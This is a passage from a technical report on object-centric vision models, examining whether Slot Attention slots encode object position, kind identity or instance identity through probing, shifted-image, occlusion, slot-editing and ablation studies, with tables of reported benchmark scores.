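*S*₂ can be above zero even for ideal slots, because the matching may find lucky pairs. Brady and colleagues therefore run the second-best matching on the true object descriptions as well, which gives a floor *S*₀. When *S*₂ is above this floor, their corrected score simplifies to

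(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / (1 − *S*₀)

With made-up values of *S*₁ = 0.95, *S*₂ = 0.40 and *S*₀ = 0.30, the corrected score is 0.79 and the uncorrected difference is 0.55.

They applied the score to Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder, trained on images of two to four flat shapes. The score generally rose as the models reconstructed images better and as each pixel came to depend on a single slot. But it combines results for *x*, *y*, size, colour and shape. A slot that encodes coordinates perfectly but size and colour poorly could get the same score as one that does the opposite, so the score can't show whether slots favour position or kind identity.

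### A language model as the probe

More recently, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, test slots on photographs using a language model as the readout. They keep the slot model fixed and train a two-layer network to translate slots into vectors that the language model can take as input. They then train this network and the language model together to answer questions about images, and test the system on existing question-answering benchmarks without further training.

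The main comparison is with DINOv2, a vision transformer that supplies 196 patch tokens, while the slot models supply seven slots. A "blind" version received random noise in place of the visual input. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the blind version scored 38.2% with the language model Phi-2, the best slot model scored 53.9%, and DINOv2 scored 57.8%. Seven slots therefore gave about 80% of the improvement over the blind version that 196 tokens gave. With a larger language model, Qwen2-7B, the three scores were 40.3%, 58.3% and 61.8%.

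Singh and colleagues also split some results by question type to see which properties slots encode. The first four columns below come from GQA, and the last two come from MM-Vet, a separate benchmark of 218 questions.

| Slot model | Attribute | Category | Object | Relation | Recognition | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | 57.6 | 45.3 | 78.0 | 47.0 | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 56.8 | 43.2 | 80.0 | 45.5 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
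| SPOT | 57.2 | 42.5 | 75.1 | 43.2 | 19.7 | 23.1 |
| Slot Diffusion | 57.4 | 39.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 20.5 | 28.9 |
| StableLSD | 56.7 | 43.4 | 75.2 | 44.2 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| mFRESA | 59.1 | 46.7 | 77.6 | 47.2 | 21.9 | 22.1 |

The first three models learn by reconstructing transformer features, while Slot Diffusion and StableLSD learn by reconstructing the image. mFRESA, which Singh and colleagues built, reconstructs both.

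This table doesn't directly show whether slots encode position or kind identity. Singh and colleagues describe the attribute questions as covering "properties or position", so one column mixes an object's colour with its location. A model could score 57% by being good at colours and poor at locations, or the other way round. Relation questions, such as what is to the left of the car, can also depend on position.

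We also can't compare the columns with each other. The object questions ask whether something exists, so many need only a yes or no and a guess is often right, while a category question has more possible answers. The table has no blind scores for the separate question types, so we can't tell how much of each column comes from guessing. It could be a lot. On another benchmark's yes-or-no questions about hypothetical changes to a scene, the blind version with Phi-2 scored 71.4%, higher than every slot model and DINOv2 (63.7%).

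The spatial column is the only one in the table devoted to location. Slot Diffusion scores highest there, at 28.9, five points ahead of the next model, but lowest on category, object and relation questions. This is weak evidence that its slots make position easier to use than kind identity, because the sample is small. Even if all 218 MM-Vet questions were spatial, a score near 25% would have a standard error of about three points. Only some of them are, so the actual error is larger.

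To find which slots an answer depends on, Singh and colleagues measured how much small changes to each slot affected the answer. They selected as many of the most influential slots as there were relevant objects, then measured how well those slots' masks overlapped with the objects. Their reported average counts wrong answers as zero overlap, so dividing it by accuracy gives the average for correct answers alone. With Phi-2, this is only 18% to 22% across the eight slot models. Sensitivity to small changes is an imperfect measure of influence, and another measure gave even lower overlaps. Still, a correct answer about a car may depend heavily on slots that mostly cover something else, so we can't assume that the car's own slot contained the information.

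### What a good score leaves open

A strong probe may compute the property it predicts from other information in the slot. In CLEVR6, for instance, distant objects look smaller, so a slot containing only an object's apparent size would give a probe some evidence about the object's position. In photographs, skies are usually at the top and roads at the bottom, so a probe could predict position fairly well from the kind of object alone.

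A probe might infer an object's position from its category and size. To control for this, researchers can predict position from the true category and size alone, then measure how much adding the slot improves the prediction. Synthetic datasets reduce the problem by choosing position independently of colour and shape. Flat scenes such as Multi-dSprites also remove the perspective cue that links size to position.

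A simpler probe can do less computation of its own, so researchers often compare linear probes with larger ones. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with question answering in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*. On CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with complex textures, a two-layer transformer answered better from the slots of DINOSAURv2 than from the DINOv2 patch tokens those slots summarise. A five-layer transformer did almost as well with the patch tokens as with the slots, so the patch tokens contained the information but needed a larger readout to extract it.

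The choice of readout may reverse a ranking. On VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that DINOSAURv2 did significantly better than DINOv2 with a two-layer readout. Singh and colleagues used Phi-2 as the readout and found the opposite, with DINOSAURv2 scoring 63.8% and DINOv2 71.2%. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also used only yes-or-no and counting questions, so the readout isn't the only difference between the studies. Still, a score from either study measures the slot model and the readout together.

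To measure how much the slot model contributes to position decoding, researchers could run the same probe on the image features averaged over the object's true mask, since those features may already contain coordinates. If the probe recovers position equally well from this average, a good score for the slot shows only that Slot Attention preserved it. Training models without position embeddings tests more directly where the information comes from.

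A low score also doesn't prove that slots lack the information, because the readout may fail to use it. Spies and colleagues gave a relational network the true properties of every object in place of learned slots. The network scored 58% at judging whether two rows of shapes had the same pattern, where guessing gives about 50%, even though it had all the information in about as simple a form as possible. A control like this shows how much of the failure comes from the readout.

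Instance identity is harder to probe because a probe needs labels that mean the same thing in every image, such as "red" or "column 50". No such label exists for being one particular car rather than the identical one beside it. Decoding different coordinates from the two cars' slots shows that position can distinguish the cars, but not whether the slots also contain some other distinguishing information. Probes on pairs of patches don't need such labels because they predict only whether two patches lie on the same object.

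Finally, the decoder may not use a property that a probe can read. Among the models Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compared, those with more readable properties also answered questions better. This shows that the information is useful to a network trained to extract it, but the slot model's own decoder had a different task and may rely on something else. Testing whether the decoder uses an object's coordinates requires an intervention.

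## What happens when the object moves and the slot is held fixed

Researchers can test whether a decoder gets an object's position from the slots or from the image. They compute the slots from one image, shift the object, and decode the old slots with the new image. The decoder took the position from the slots if the object's mask stays at the old place, and from the new image if the mask follows the object.

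### The shifted-image test

Sabri and colleagues ran this test on a video frame and a copy with the whole frame shifted. With two context-free decoders, MLP and SlotMixer, the object's mask stayed where the object had been. With the context-aware decoder of their own model, SemanticSlots, the mask moved with the object. They show one example and give no score.

The context-free decoders receive no input from the new image, so their output for the shifted frame must be identical to their output for the original. The slots do contain position in this case, but any successful reconstruction already shows that. We can learn something new from the test only with a context-aware decoder.

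In SemanticSlots, the decoder builds an internal vector for each patch from the features of earlier patches, and this vector attends to the slots. After training, Sabri and colleagues discard the reconstructed features and assign each patch to the slot that gets the most attention. In their equations the queries come from the patches, although they sometimes describe the slots as queries that search the frame. A patch on the shifted car is assigned to the car's slot because its features look like those of a car.

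### Slots frozen for 36 frames

A longer version of the test uses real motion. Sabri and colleagues computed slots from the first frame of videos in YouTube-VIS, a collection of everyday footage with labelled objects, and reused them unchanged for the next 36 frames. They measured mean best overlap (mBO). To calculate it, they matched each true object with the predicted mask that fit it best, divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered, and averaged the results. The score fell by 19.5% with the MLP decoder, 14.7% with SlotMixer and 1.4% with the context-aware decoder.

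The context-free decoders produce the same masks for all 36 frames, so the drop in their scores measures how far the objects moved. The objects apparently didn't move far, since these fixed masks kept at least four-fifths of their score. For comparison, a perfect mask of a rectangular object loses 19.5% of its overlap when the object slides sideways by 11% of its own width. (This treats the percentages as shares of the starting score. Sabri and colleagues also write of a "20-point" gap, which would mean a larger loss.) The context-aware decoder clearly did better, but these videos seem to be an easy test of tracking a moving object.

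Sabri and colleagues also trained a control to check that the benefit came from the frame's features and not from using a transformer. Its transformer decoder still attended to the slots but received position embeddings instead of the earlier patch features. On YouTube-VIS, ARI fell from 86.6 to 45.8 and mBO from 62.8 to 40.0.

The features therefore matter a great deal for segmentation, but it's less clear how much of the drop is due to position. The scores of 86.6 and 62.8 are for the "Refined" version of SemanticSlots, which updates its slots at every frame, so outdated positions probably don't explain the gap. ARI also counts the background here, and Sabri and colleagues attribute much of their high ARI to using fewer slots, which keeps the model from splitting the background.

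Their tables disagree slightly about the same configurations:

| Version | mBO, timing table | ARI, timing table | mBO, ablation table | ARI, ablation table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60.8 | 86.4 | 60.8 | 84.1 |
| Refined | 62.1 | 86.9 | 62.8 | 86.6 |

Updating the slots at every frame therefore raises ARI by either 0.5 or 2.5 points. With either figure, the main finding holds that slots from the first frame work nearly as well as updated ones, at least for objects already visible in that frame. The frozen version misses a skateboarder who enters later because he has no slot.

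A context-aware decoder didn't guarantee stable masks under every kind of training, which complicates the claim that the decoder alone is responsible. Sabri and colleagues also put the same decoder into VideoSAUR, an earlier model trained on video, and it reached an mBO of 59.8. When they removed the part of that model that predicts the next frame's slots, mBO fell to 43.7. They suggest that the video components make training harder when combined with this decoder.

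### Whether the slots are position-invariant

Sabri and colleagues conclude that their slots are "position-invariant", which strictly means that a slot stays the same when its object moves. But their tests hold the slots fixed, so they can't show whether the slots would have changed. Researchers could test this by running Slot Attention on the original and shifted frames, with the same starting values, and comparing the resulting slots. Sabri and colleagues report neither this comparison nor a probe for position.

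A slot can contain position, and the decoder can even use it, without the shifted-image test detecting either. Suppose a patch gives a slot 4 points if their contents match and 1 point if the patch lies on the side of the image where the slot's object was. The slots come from a frame with a car on the left, and the road covers both sides. The car then moves to the right:

| Patch in the new frame | Score for the car's slot | Score for the road's slot |
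|---|---|---|
| Car, on the right | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Road, on the left | 0 + 1 = 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Every patch goes to the correct slot, so the mask follows the car even though the car's slot still encodes the position "left". When the objects look different, position has too little influence to change which slot a patch goes to.

Position decides which slot takes an object when the objects look the same. If the first frame has identical cars on the left and right, each car's patches give 5 points to their own slot and 4 to the other, so the model separates the cars by position. If both cars then drive into the right half, all their patches give 4 points to the left car's slot and 5 to the right car's, so the right car's slot takes both. A shifted-image test would therefore reveal more about the slots' contents with look-alike objects than with a single object.

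Sabri and colleagues showed that their decoder can segment most of these videos without up-to-date coordinates from the slots. The slots may still contain coordinates. That question has not been settled, but the position information in the patch tokens gives some reason to expect that they do.

### Identical objects and persistent identity

Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that their model prioritizes matching by appearance over following individual objects, which can make identical objects ambiguous. In this report's terms, the slots work well for kind identity but have more difficulty with instance identity. If two cars' slots contain only "red car", every patch on either car matches both slots equally well, so the decoder has no basis for giving each slot its own car.

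Persistent identity is out of reach for the frozen version, whatever its slots contain. Its masks for frame *t* depend only on the slots from the first frame and on frame *t* itself:

masks(*t*) = *f*(*S*₀, *x*ₜ)

In one of the two videos, the red cars swap places, and in the other they stay still. Both videos have the same first and last frames, so *S*₀ and *x*ₜ are the same, and the model must produce the same masks at the end of both. But after the swap, the car on the left is a different car. The model can't represent this because it doesn't use the frames in between. The argument covers only objects that look exactly alike. If one car had a dent, a slot that recorded the dent could follow that car.

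### Models that pass slots from frame to frame

Most video models do have a memory of the frames in between. A predictor estimates each slot's value in the next frame, and Slot Attention starts from these estimates and corrects them using the new frame's features. Because slot 3 in one frame is computed from slot 3 in the previous frame, researchers treat the slot's number as the object's identity over time.

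*Slot State Space Models* takes this separation of histories further. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Slot State Space Models*, give each slot *k* a hidden state *h*ₖ, which they update as

*h*ₖ(*t*) = *A*ₖ *h*ₖ(*t* − 1) + *B*ₖ *s*ₖ(*t*)

where *s*ₖ(*t*) is the slot's current input and the matrices *A*ₖ and *B*ₖ depend only on that input. A later step lets the slots exchange information. With such a state, a model could record that the left-hand car is moving right and expect it on the right after the cars cross.

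This kind of memory is fragile when an object disappears. *iSEE* traces the problem to the step in which Slot Attention rescales each slot's shares to add up to 1. Suppose a ball rolls behind a box, and its slot receives shares of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 from three box patches and none from any other patch. Rescaling turns these shares into 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The slot then receives a full-strength update from the box, and after a few frames it may describe the box instead of the ball.

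The proposed remedy is to hold the slot fixed on purpose. The model compares the shares each slot receives around its object's last known position with the largest that slot received earlier in the video. If the ratio falls below a threshold, the model treats the object as hidden and stops updating the slot's appearance until the object seems to be back.

Persistent identity was measured by how often the slot that held an object before an occlusion still held it afterwards. The videos come from LA-CATER, a dataset of computer-generated scenes in which cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it away. The percentages below are for videos shot with a static camera, grouped by length of occlusion.

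| Model | Up to 1 s | About 1–2 s | About 2–4 s | Over 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 63.4 | 27.3 | 20.4 | 23.9 |
| RandSF.Q | 56.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 21.1 |
| Loci-Looped | 53.1 | 33.3 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| iSEE | 95.1 | 86.4 | 91.8 | 77.5 |
| RAM | 90.2 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

RAM is a tracker trained with human labels, and Loci-Looped receives a picture of the background. The other three learn from the video alone. The four columns share only 183 occlusions, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, SlotContrast and RandSF.Q clearly lose most objects that stay hidden for more than a second. SlotContrast is trained to make each slot resemble itself in the previous frame more than it resembles any other slot, but this training doesn't keep the slot on a hidden object.

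Adding only the slot-holding rule to SlotContrast raised its overall rate from 32.2% to 77.6%. Its slots still mixed appearance and position in one vector, so overwriting, rather than this mixture, was the main reason it lost objects. But a held slot doesn't indicate where the hidden object has gone. On a 100-point score for locating hidden objects, the rule raised SlotContrast only from 6.6 to 19.6, whereas the full model, which stores position separately and keeps updating it, scored 80.9.

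iSEE can still confuse similar objects. A slot can move to a look-alike while its own object is hidden, or the model can release the slot to a look-alike before the object returns. Results were also much weaker on real driving videos, where cars returned to their own slot after 48.4% of occlusions, though this was still higher than SlotContrast's 29.0%.

*TSA* (2026) similarly lets slots become inactive while keeping their contents. For the longest occlusions, it scored 23.7 on HOTA and 22.0 on IDF1, two tracking measures that reward a model for keeping the same label on the same object. Both scores are higher than those of any earlier method in the comparison, even for objects that were never hidden, but still low on a 100-point scale. Its slots also changed less from frame to frame than those of RandSF.Q. This is weaker evidence of stable identity, because a rule that stops updates makes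 slots change less whether or not they are on the right object.

*Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) instead gives each slot one state for current appearance and another for lasting identity. On MOVi-C, a set of computer-generated videos of falling objects, the appearance state varied over time 1.33 times as much as the identity state, a modest difference given their different purposes. In example videos, the model kept the same slot on a bear that disappeared behind a waterfall and reappeared, while SlotContrast and RandSF.Q were unstable. Because there was only one bear, this example tests whether a slot can follow an object through an occlusion, but not whether the model can distinguish one bear from another.

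### Moving a slot into another scene

Researchers can also hold a slot fixed and change everything around it by moving it into a different scene. In a typical procedure, described in *When Slots Compete* (2026), the experimenters pick the slots whose masks overlap a chosen object in image B, add them to the slots of image A, and decode the combined set.

If the object appears at the coordinates it had in image B, the slot contained its position. If it appears somewhere else that suits the new scene, the decoder determined its position. Researchers would need to repeat this with many objects, because an object that was in the middle of B and appears in the middle of A fits both explanations.

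Most published transfers were done for a different purpose, to make convincing new images. *Object-Centric Slot Diffusion* (2023) describes inserting objects, removing them and swapping backgrounds in computer-drawn scenes. It also describes replacing the face in a portrait while keeping the hairstyle, clothing and background. The new face appears in the right place, but faces usually occupy about the same place in portraits, so the slot might have supplied the position, or the decoder might have inferred it from the hair and shoulders.

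In *DORSal* (2023), an image generator receives half the slots of one three-dimensional scene and half the slots of another. It draws the transferred objects with shadows and lighting that suit the combined scene. A transferred object's appearance therefore depends partly on the other slots, and its position might too.

Transfers can also fail because a slot doesn't contain exactly one object. *Learning to Compose* (2024) reports that with earlier models, a removed object sometimes stayed in the picture, and adding an object sometimes changed the object's identity or the background. When an object appears in an unexpected place in such a model, the result is hard to interpret because part of the object may already have been in another slot.

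The need for separate position information is clearer in video. *Compositional Video Synthesis by Temporal Object-Centric Learning* (2025) shows a white dog replaced by a black one across the frames of a video. For the black dog to follow the white dog's path, the decoder needs a source for that path other than the black dog's appearance. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* includes a design that explicitly gives the decoder each object's pose for this purpose.

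Some models move an object without changing its slot. In *Slot-guided Volumetric Object Radiance Fields* (2024), a separate network draws each object in three dimensions from its slot and a set of coordinates. To move a chair, the experimenters shift the coordinates they feed to its network. The chair moves even if its slot contains its original position, because the whole coordinate system has moved. The success of such an edit therefore doesn't show whether the slot separates position from appearance.

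### Changing one direction in a slot

Editing a slot gives more direct evidence. *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* (2023) applies learned changes to one slot over five steps and leaves the others unchanged. In the decoded images, only that slot's object moves, and it stops when a wall or another object blocks it. The decoder must therefore get the object's position from that slot.

Such an edit may change many of the slot's numbers at once, so it leaves open whether some part of the slot controls position without affecting appearance. *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels* (2024) reports an experiment that varied each of the 16 numbers in an object's vector in turn. Two of them moved the object, along roughly perpendicular lines at an arbitrary angle to the image. Three others changed its colour and another its size, while shape and orientation were mixed across several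 numbers. Position was therefore among the more cleanly separated properties in this model.

*Neural Language of Thought Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a model that divides each slot into blocks. Replacing one block moved an object left or right. Replacing another changed its colour but not its shape, size or position, apart from some inconsistencies, such as a cylinder that disappeared. This result is weak evidence about ordinary slots because the model was designed to divide slots into blocks.

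In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary slots. They made pairs of images that differ in one property of one object and subtracted the object's slot in one image from its slot in the other. They then did the same for another object undergoing the same change. If a slot is a sum of separate contributions from colour, shape and position, the two differences should point in the same direction and have a cosine similarity of 1. Unrelated directions would give about 0.

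| Dataset and model | Same change | Different changes |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy, Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Easy, SLATE+ | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| CLEVR-Hard, Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Hard, SLATE+ | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex, SLATE+ | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex, Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C, CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The same change produces similar but not identical directions in different objects. A cosine of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees. When Gandhi and colleagues added one of these differences to another object's slot and decoded the result, the corresponding property changed as expected in their example images.

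A slot can pass this test even if each of its entries mixes position and appearance. In the earlier slot (*a* + *p*, *a* − *p*), moving the object by 0.1 always adds (0.1, −0.1), whatever its appearance, so the cosine would be exactly 1.

The averages in the table also combine position with colour, shape and other properties. A separate figure for position in SLATE+, which has a transformer decoder, would be especially useful because it could help show whether slots trained with such decoders still contain position.

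Gandhi and colleagues estimate separately how many dimensions the slot differences for each property occupy. For Slot Attention on CLEVR-Easy, two estimates give 3.2 and 5.6 dimensions for position, 2.9 and 4.9 for colour, and 2.1 and 3.7 for shape. CLEVR objects stand on a flat floor, so their position has only two dimensions. If slots stored position as two fixed directions, neither estimate could exceed 2. Some of the excess may be noise, but it may also mean that the direction for "move left" depends on where the object starts or what it looks like.

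Giving a slot an explicit position variable doesn't guarantee that position and appearance can be edited separately. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*GeoCo-SAVi*, 2026) studied Invariant Slot Attention, which gives each slot an appearance vector, a position and a scale. They found that swapping only the appearance could move or resize the object, and that the position variable could differ from the centre of the object the decoder drew. They then changed the decoder and trained it with swapped appearances, so that an object would stay in place when given another object's appearance. In simple computer-drawn scenes, this cut the distance between the position variable and the drawn object's centre by nearly 90%.

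## Models trained with position added, removed or kept separate

Researchers can also train two versions of a model that differ only in how they handle position. This comparison is evidence about the design, not about what a trained model relies on, because each version learns from scratch and can make up for what it lacks. For example, a model without coordinates might learn to locate objects by their distance from the image border. If it does as well as the standard version, the task doesn't require coordinates, but the standard version may still use them. To test that, researchers would have to remove the coordinates from the standard version after training.

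Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each version needs to be trained several times. Most of these studies measure how well the slots divide the image, usually with ARI. A higher score means a change helped the model find objects, which is only indirect evidence of what the slots contain.

### Training without position embeddings

Locatello and colleagues trained Slot Attention with and without position embeddings on two tasks. In the supervised task, the model had to predict the properties of each object in a CLEVR scene. Without the embeddings, it still predicted categorical properties such as colour and shape but was clearly worse at predicting position. In the unsupervised task, on CLEVR6, ARI was significantly lower without the embeddings. They plot these results but don't print the values for the version without embeddings, so the size of each drop is hard to state.

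Kind identity therefore doesn't depend on the embeddings, at least in simple scenes, but grouping does, as the example of the four red patches suggests. Exact duplicates are uncommon in CLEVR, but similar patches are common. With eight equally common colours, at least two objects share a colour in 92% of six-object scenes.

The version without embeddings probably still had a little position information. Convolutional networks often pad the image's border with zeros, and a network can use this padding to estimate where a feature lies. In small networks like the one Locatello and colleagues used, the effect is limited to the edges of the image.

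### A separate coordinate frame for each slot

When Slot Attention uses absolute coordinates, the same car produces different inputs on the left and right of an image, and the model has to learn from examples that both are the same kind of thing. *Invariant Slot Attention* (Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each slot its own coordinates, centred on its object.

Each slot *j* has an appearance vector, a centre *c*ⱼ and a scale *σ*ⱼ. If patch *i* lies at *g*ᵢ in the image, its coordinate relative to slot *j* is

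*d*ᵢⱼ = (*g*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ) / *σ*ⱼ

The model does this for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, then computes the keys and values:

*k*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*Ax*ᵢ + *Gd*ᵢⱼ),  *v*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*Bx*ᵢ + *Gd*ᵢⱼ)

Here *G* is a learned linear map and *f* a small network. In ordinary Slot Attention a patch has one key and one value, but here it has a separate pair for every slot. The slots then compete as before, and the resulting weights *w*ᵢⱼ give each slot a new centre and scale:

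*c*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*g*ᵢ

*σ*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ(*g*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)²)

A slot's centre and scale are the weighted mean and spread of the places it attends to. The model updates them in every round, and runs one extra round that changes them but not the appearance vector.

The spatial broadcast decoder adds position back, because it now uses grid coordinates relative to the slot's final centre and scale. To draw the car further right, it needs a different centre but can use the same appearance vector.

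In the earlier example, one red object had patches at −4.5 and −3.5 and the other at 3.5 and 4.5. Suppose the slots have centres −4 and 4, each with scale 0.5. Each object's patches then lie at −1 and +1 in its own slot's frame, so both slots receive the same values and can end up with the same appearance vector. They still win different patches, because the patch at −4.5 lies at −1 in the left slot's frame and at −17 in the right slot's. The appearance vectors then contain only kind identity, and the centres distinguish the two objects.

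The table shows the average scores Biza and colleagues reported for ordinary Slot Attention, a version with relative position, and one with relative position and scale. Every row except the first shows foreground ARI, which excludes the background.

| Dataset | Slot Attention | Relative position | Relative position and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects Room (ARI with background) | 63.0 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
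| MultiShapeNet | 56.8 | 71.2 | 69.8 |
| CLEVR | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| CLEVRTex, small network | 54.5 | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| CLEVRTex, ResNet-34 | 91.3 | 87.4 | 92.9 |
| Waymo Open, ResNet-34 | 27.6 | – | 39.8 |

On CLEVRTex, relative position and scale add 24 points when a small convolutional network extracts the image features, but less than 2 with a larger one, ResNet-34. The smaller gain is within the normal variation between runs of Slot Attention, which had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. A good feature extractor can apparently provide much of the same benefit as relative coordinates. But on Waymo images, which come from cameras on cars, the gain is 12 points even with ResNet-34.

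Majellaro, Collu and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning*, retrained both models, with three runs each. Invariant Slot Attention had the higher foreground ARI on all four of their datasets. But when the background was counted, its ARI on CLEVR6 was 84.1, compared with 92.8 for the other model.

Biza and colleagues also tested a version that used relative coordinates only in the decoder and kept absolute coordinates in the encoder. They compared it on CLEVRTex, using ResNet-34, with the full version, which here also handled rotation. Foreground ARI was almost the same (93.4 against 93.3 for the full version), but the decoder-only version's reconstruction error was about 8% higher. They suggest that slots that mix appearance with position generalise less well to new combinations of the two. On Waymo Open, the decoder-only version scored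 32.4, compared with 39.8 for the full version.

### Whether the appearance vector is free of position

The appearance vector should be invariant by construction, but only if the image features do not already contain position and the centres and scales start from random values. Biza and colleagues say that neither condition always holds. ResNet-34 features contain clear traces of absolute position, which the network can get from the padded border, and in most of their experiments the model learned a starting centre and scale for each slot. Features from a vision transformer with position embeddings would also break the first condition.

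One variant gave slots some absolute position information by adding each slot's centre, scale and rotation to its vector just before every update. With the small network on CLEVRTex, this raised foreground ARI from 79.6 to 85.4. With ResNet-34 it made no significant difference, probably because that network's features already encoded position.

In the most informative test of invariance, Biza and colleagues trained on Tetrominoes images with objects only in the left part, then tested on images with objects anywhere. The version with relative position did better than ordinary Slot Attention, which suggests that what the ordinary version learns about shapes depends partly on where the shapes appeared in training. In a separate experiment with 64 to 1,024 training images, the relative version matched ordinary Slot Attention with a quarter to half as many images. It kept this advantage even though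 the training images were shifted at random, because shifting a whole image doesn't move its objects independently.

These tests measure segmentation, so they don't establish what the appearance vector contains. Biza and colleagues also move, resize and rotate objects by changing a slot's frame. But as with the chair in the previous section, the edit would move the object even if its appearance vector contained its old position. They don't probe the appearance vectors for position, or compare them before and after an object moves. Huang and colleagues later found that swapping only the appearance vectors could move or resize an object, which suggests that these vectors still contain some information about position.

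Full invariance may not be desirable for every task. When Biza and colleagues trained the models to predict depth instead of colour on Waymo Open, relative position had no advantage, and both versions scored 40.6. As a car drives away, its depth changes but its colour doesn't. Adding absolute coordinates back to the relative ones raised the average to 45.2, although the runs varied widely.

### Separating texture from shape

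DISA, a model by Majellaro and colleagues, keeps Invariant Slot Attention's position and scale but splits the rest of the slot, the appearance vector, into a shape vector and a texture vector. Texture here includes colour and material.

The model computes the shape vector from a version of the image passed through an edge filter, which removes much of the colour, and computes the texture vector from the original image. One decoder draws each object's mask from the shape vector alone, and another fills in the object's colours using both vectors. The second decoder gets the shape vector so that the texture vector doesn't have to store shape as well. A penalty on how much the vectors vary across slots discourages storing unnecessary information in either.

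The separation was tested by training probes to predict a property from the vector that should not contain it, such as colour from the shape vector. On Tetrominoes and Multi-dSprites, these probes did no better than guessing. On CLEVR6, colour stayed in the texture vector, but some shape information leaked into the texture vector and some material information leaked into the shape vector. Information also leaked on CLEVRTex.

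Giving a property its own part of the slot doesn't keep it out of the other parts, even in a model designed for that purpose. The same could be true of position, but the probes here tested only for shape, colour and material, not for whether the shape and texture vectors also contain position.

Majellaro and colleagues exchanged texture vectors between objects, and the objects stayed in place. But the design guarantees this, because the texture vector does not affect the masks. Exchanging shape vectors would be a harder test, because the mask decoder could then put an object in the wrong place.

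### Favouring nearby patches

Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) make the opposite change in *Spotlight Attention*, giving position more influence over grouping. They argue that Slot Attention receives coordinates but nothing in particular makes it group nearby patches, so one slot may take patches from all over the image. They add a bias *b*ᵢⱼ to the score *m*ᵢⱼ of each patch *i* and slot *j* before the softmax.

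While processing an image, the model adjusts these biases to keep the slots' regions apart. If slot *j* attends to places with centre *c*ⱼ and variance *V*ⱼ, the penalty for slots *j* and *l* is

exp(−|*c*ⱼ − *c*ₗ|² / (*V*ⱼ + *V*ₗ))

The penalty is 1 when two slots have the same centre and close to 0 when their centres are far apart relative to their spread. A second penalty keeps the biases small, so appearance can still outweigh them.

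Compact regions are not always whole objects. The long red bar with its middle hidden behind a tree has visible patches at −4.5, −3.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the tree's slot has centre 0 and variance 1. If one slot takes both ends of the bar, its centre is also 0, and the penalty is at its maximum of 1. If each end gets its own slot, the penalty between either end and the tree is about 0.000003, so the bias wrongly favours splitting the bar between two slots.

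It still helped on the datasets Chakravarthy and colleagues used, where most objects are presumably compact. They added it to Slot Attention; to BO-QSA, a variant whose slots start from learned values; and to DINOSAUR, which uses features from a pretrained vision transformer.

| Model and dataset | Foreground ARI without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, ObjectsRoom | 86 | 87 |
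| Slot Attention, Multi-dSprites | 91 | 94 |
| Slot Attention, CLEVRTex | 62 | 71 |
| BO-QSA, CLEVRTex | 80 | 87 |
| DINOSAUR, MOVi-C | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| DINOSAUR, MOVi-E | 65.1 | 70.4 |

With only three runs each, the smaller gains for Slot Attention could be due to chance. The DINOSAUR results are more precise, with standard errors below one point. An explicit preference for nearby patches improved grouping there even though a vision transformer's patch tokens already carry position, so having position in the features is not enough for a model to make full use of it. The preference changes which patches a slot receives, not what it stores about them, so the gains don't imply that the finished slots contain more information about position.

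The bias also starts from learned values, which give every slot a default region of the image. Chakravarthy and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt the model on unfamiliar data, but report that it scored 88 with the bias and 86 without it on a version of CLEVRTex made to test models on such data. That version changes the objects' textures and shapes, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles objects in unusual places. Training with objects only on the left of the image and testing with them everywhere, as Biza and colleagues did, would be a better check.

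Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, separate the effects of favouring compact regions and of putting position into the slots. One addition smooths each slot's attention with a learned filter, so that isolated patches count for less. The other predicts an object's coordinates from its slot, turns the prediction into a vector, and adds that vector to the slot. The table shows average ARI over ten runs, including the background.

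| Dataset | Slot Attention | With smoothing | With coordinates | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR6 | 63.0 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 90.3 |
| CLEVRTex | 38.1 | 55.6 | 40.4 | 59.4 |
| PTR | 19.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| MOVi-C | 25.9 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 34.6 |

Both additions help, but the comparison somewhat favours the coordinate predictor, which also learns from labels giving the centres of 75% of the objects in 10% of the images. On CLEVR6, a simpler model that used such labels only to set the slots' starting values reached 90.7, so the labels alone may explain the gain on that dataset. On PTR, a dataset of objects made of several parts, the simpler model reached only 21.4, so how the coordinates were used probably mattered there.

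Slots can also rely too much on position. On PTR, ordinary Slot Attention often divided the image into stripes. Kim and colleagues assume that the slots followed the position embeddings because the objects' patterns were harder to learn. They don't test this, for example by training on PTR without the embeddings.

### Slots tied to a place

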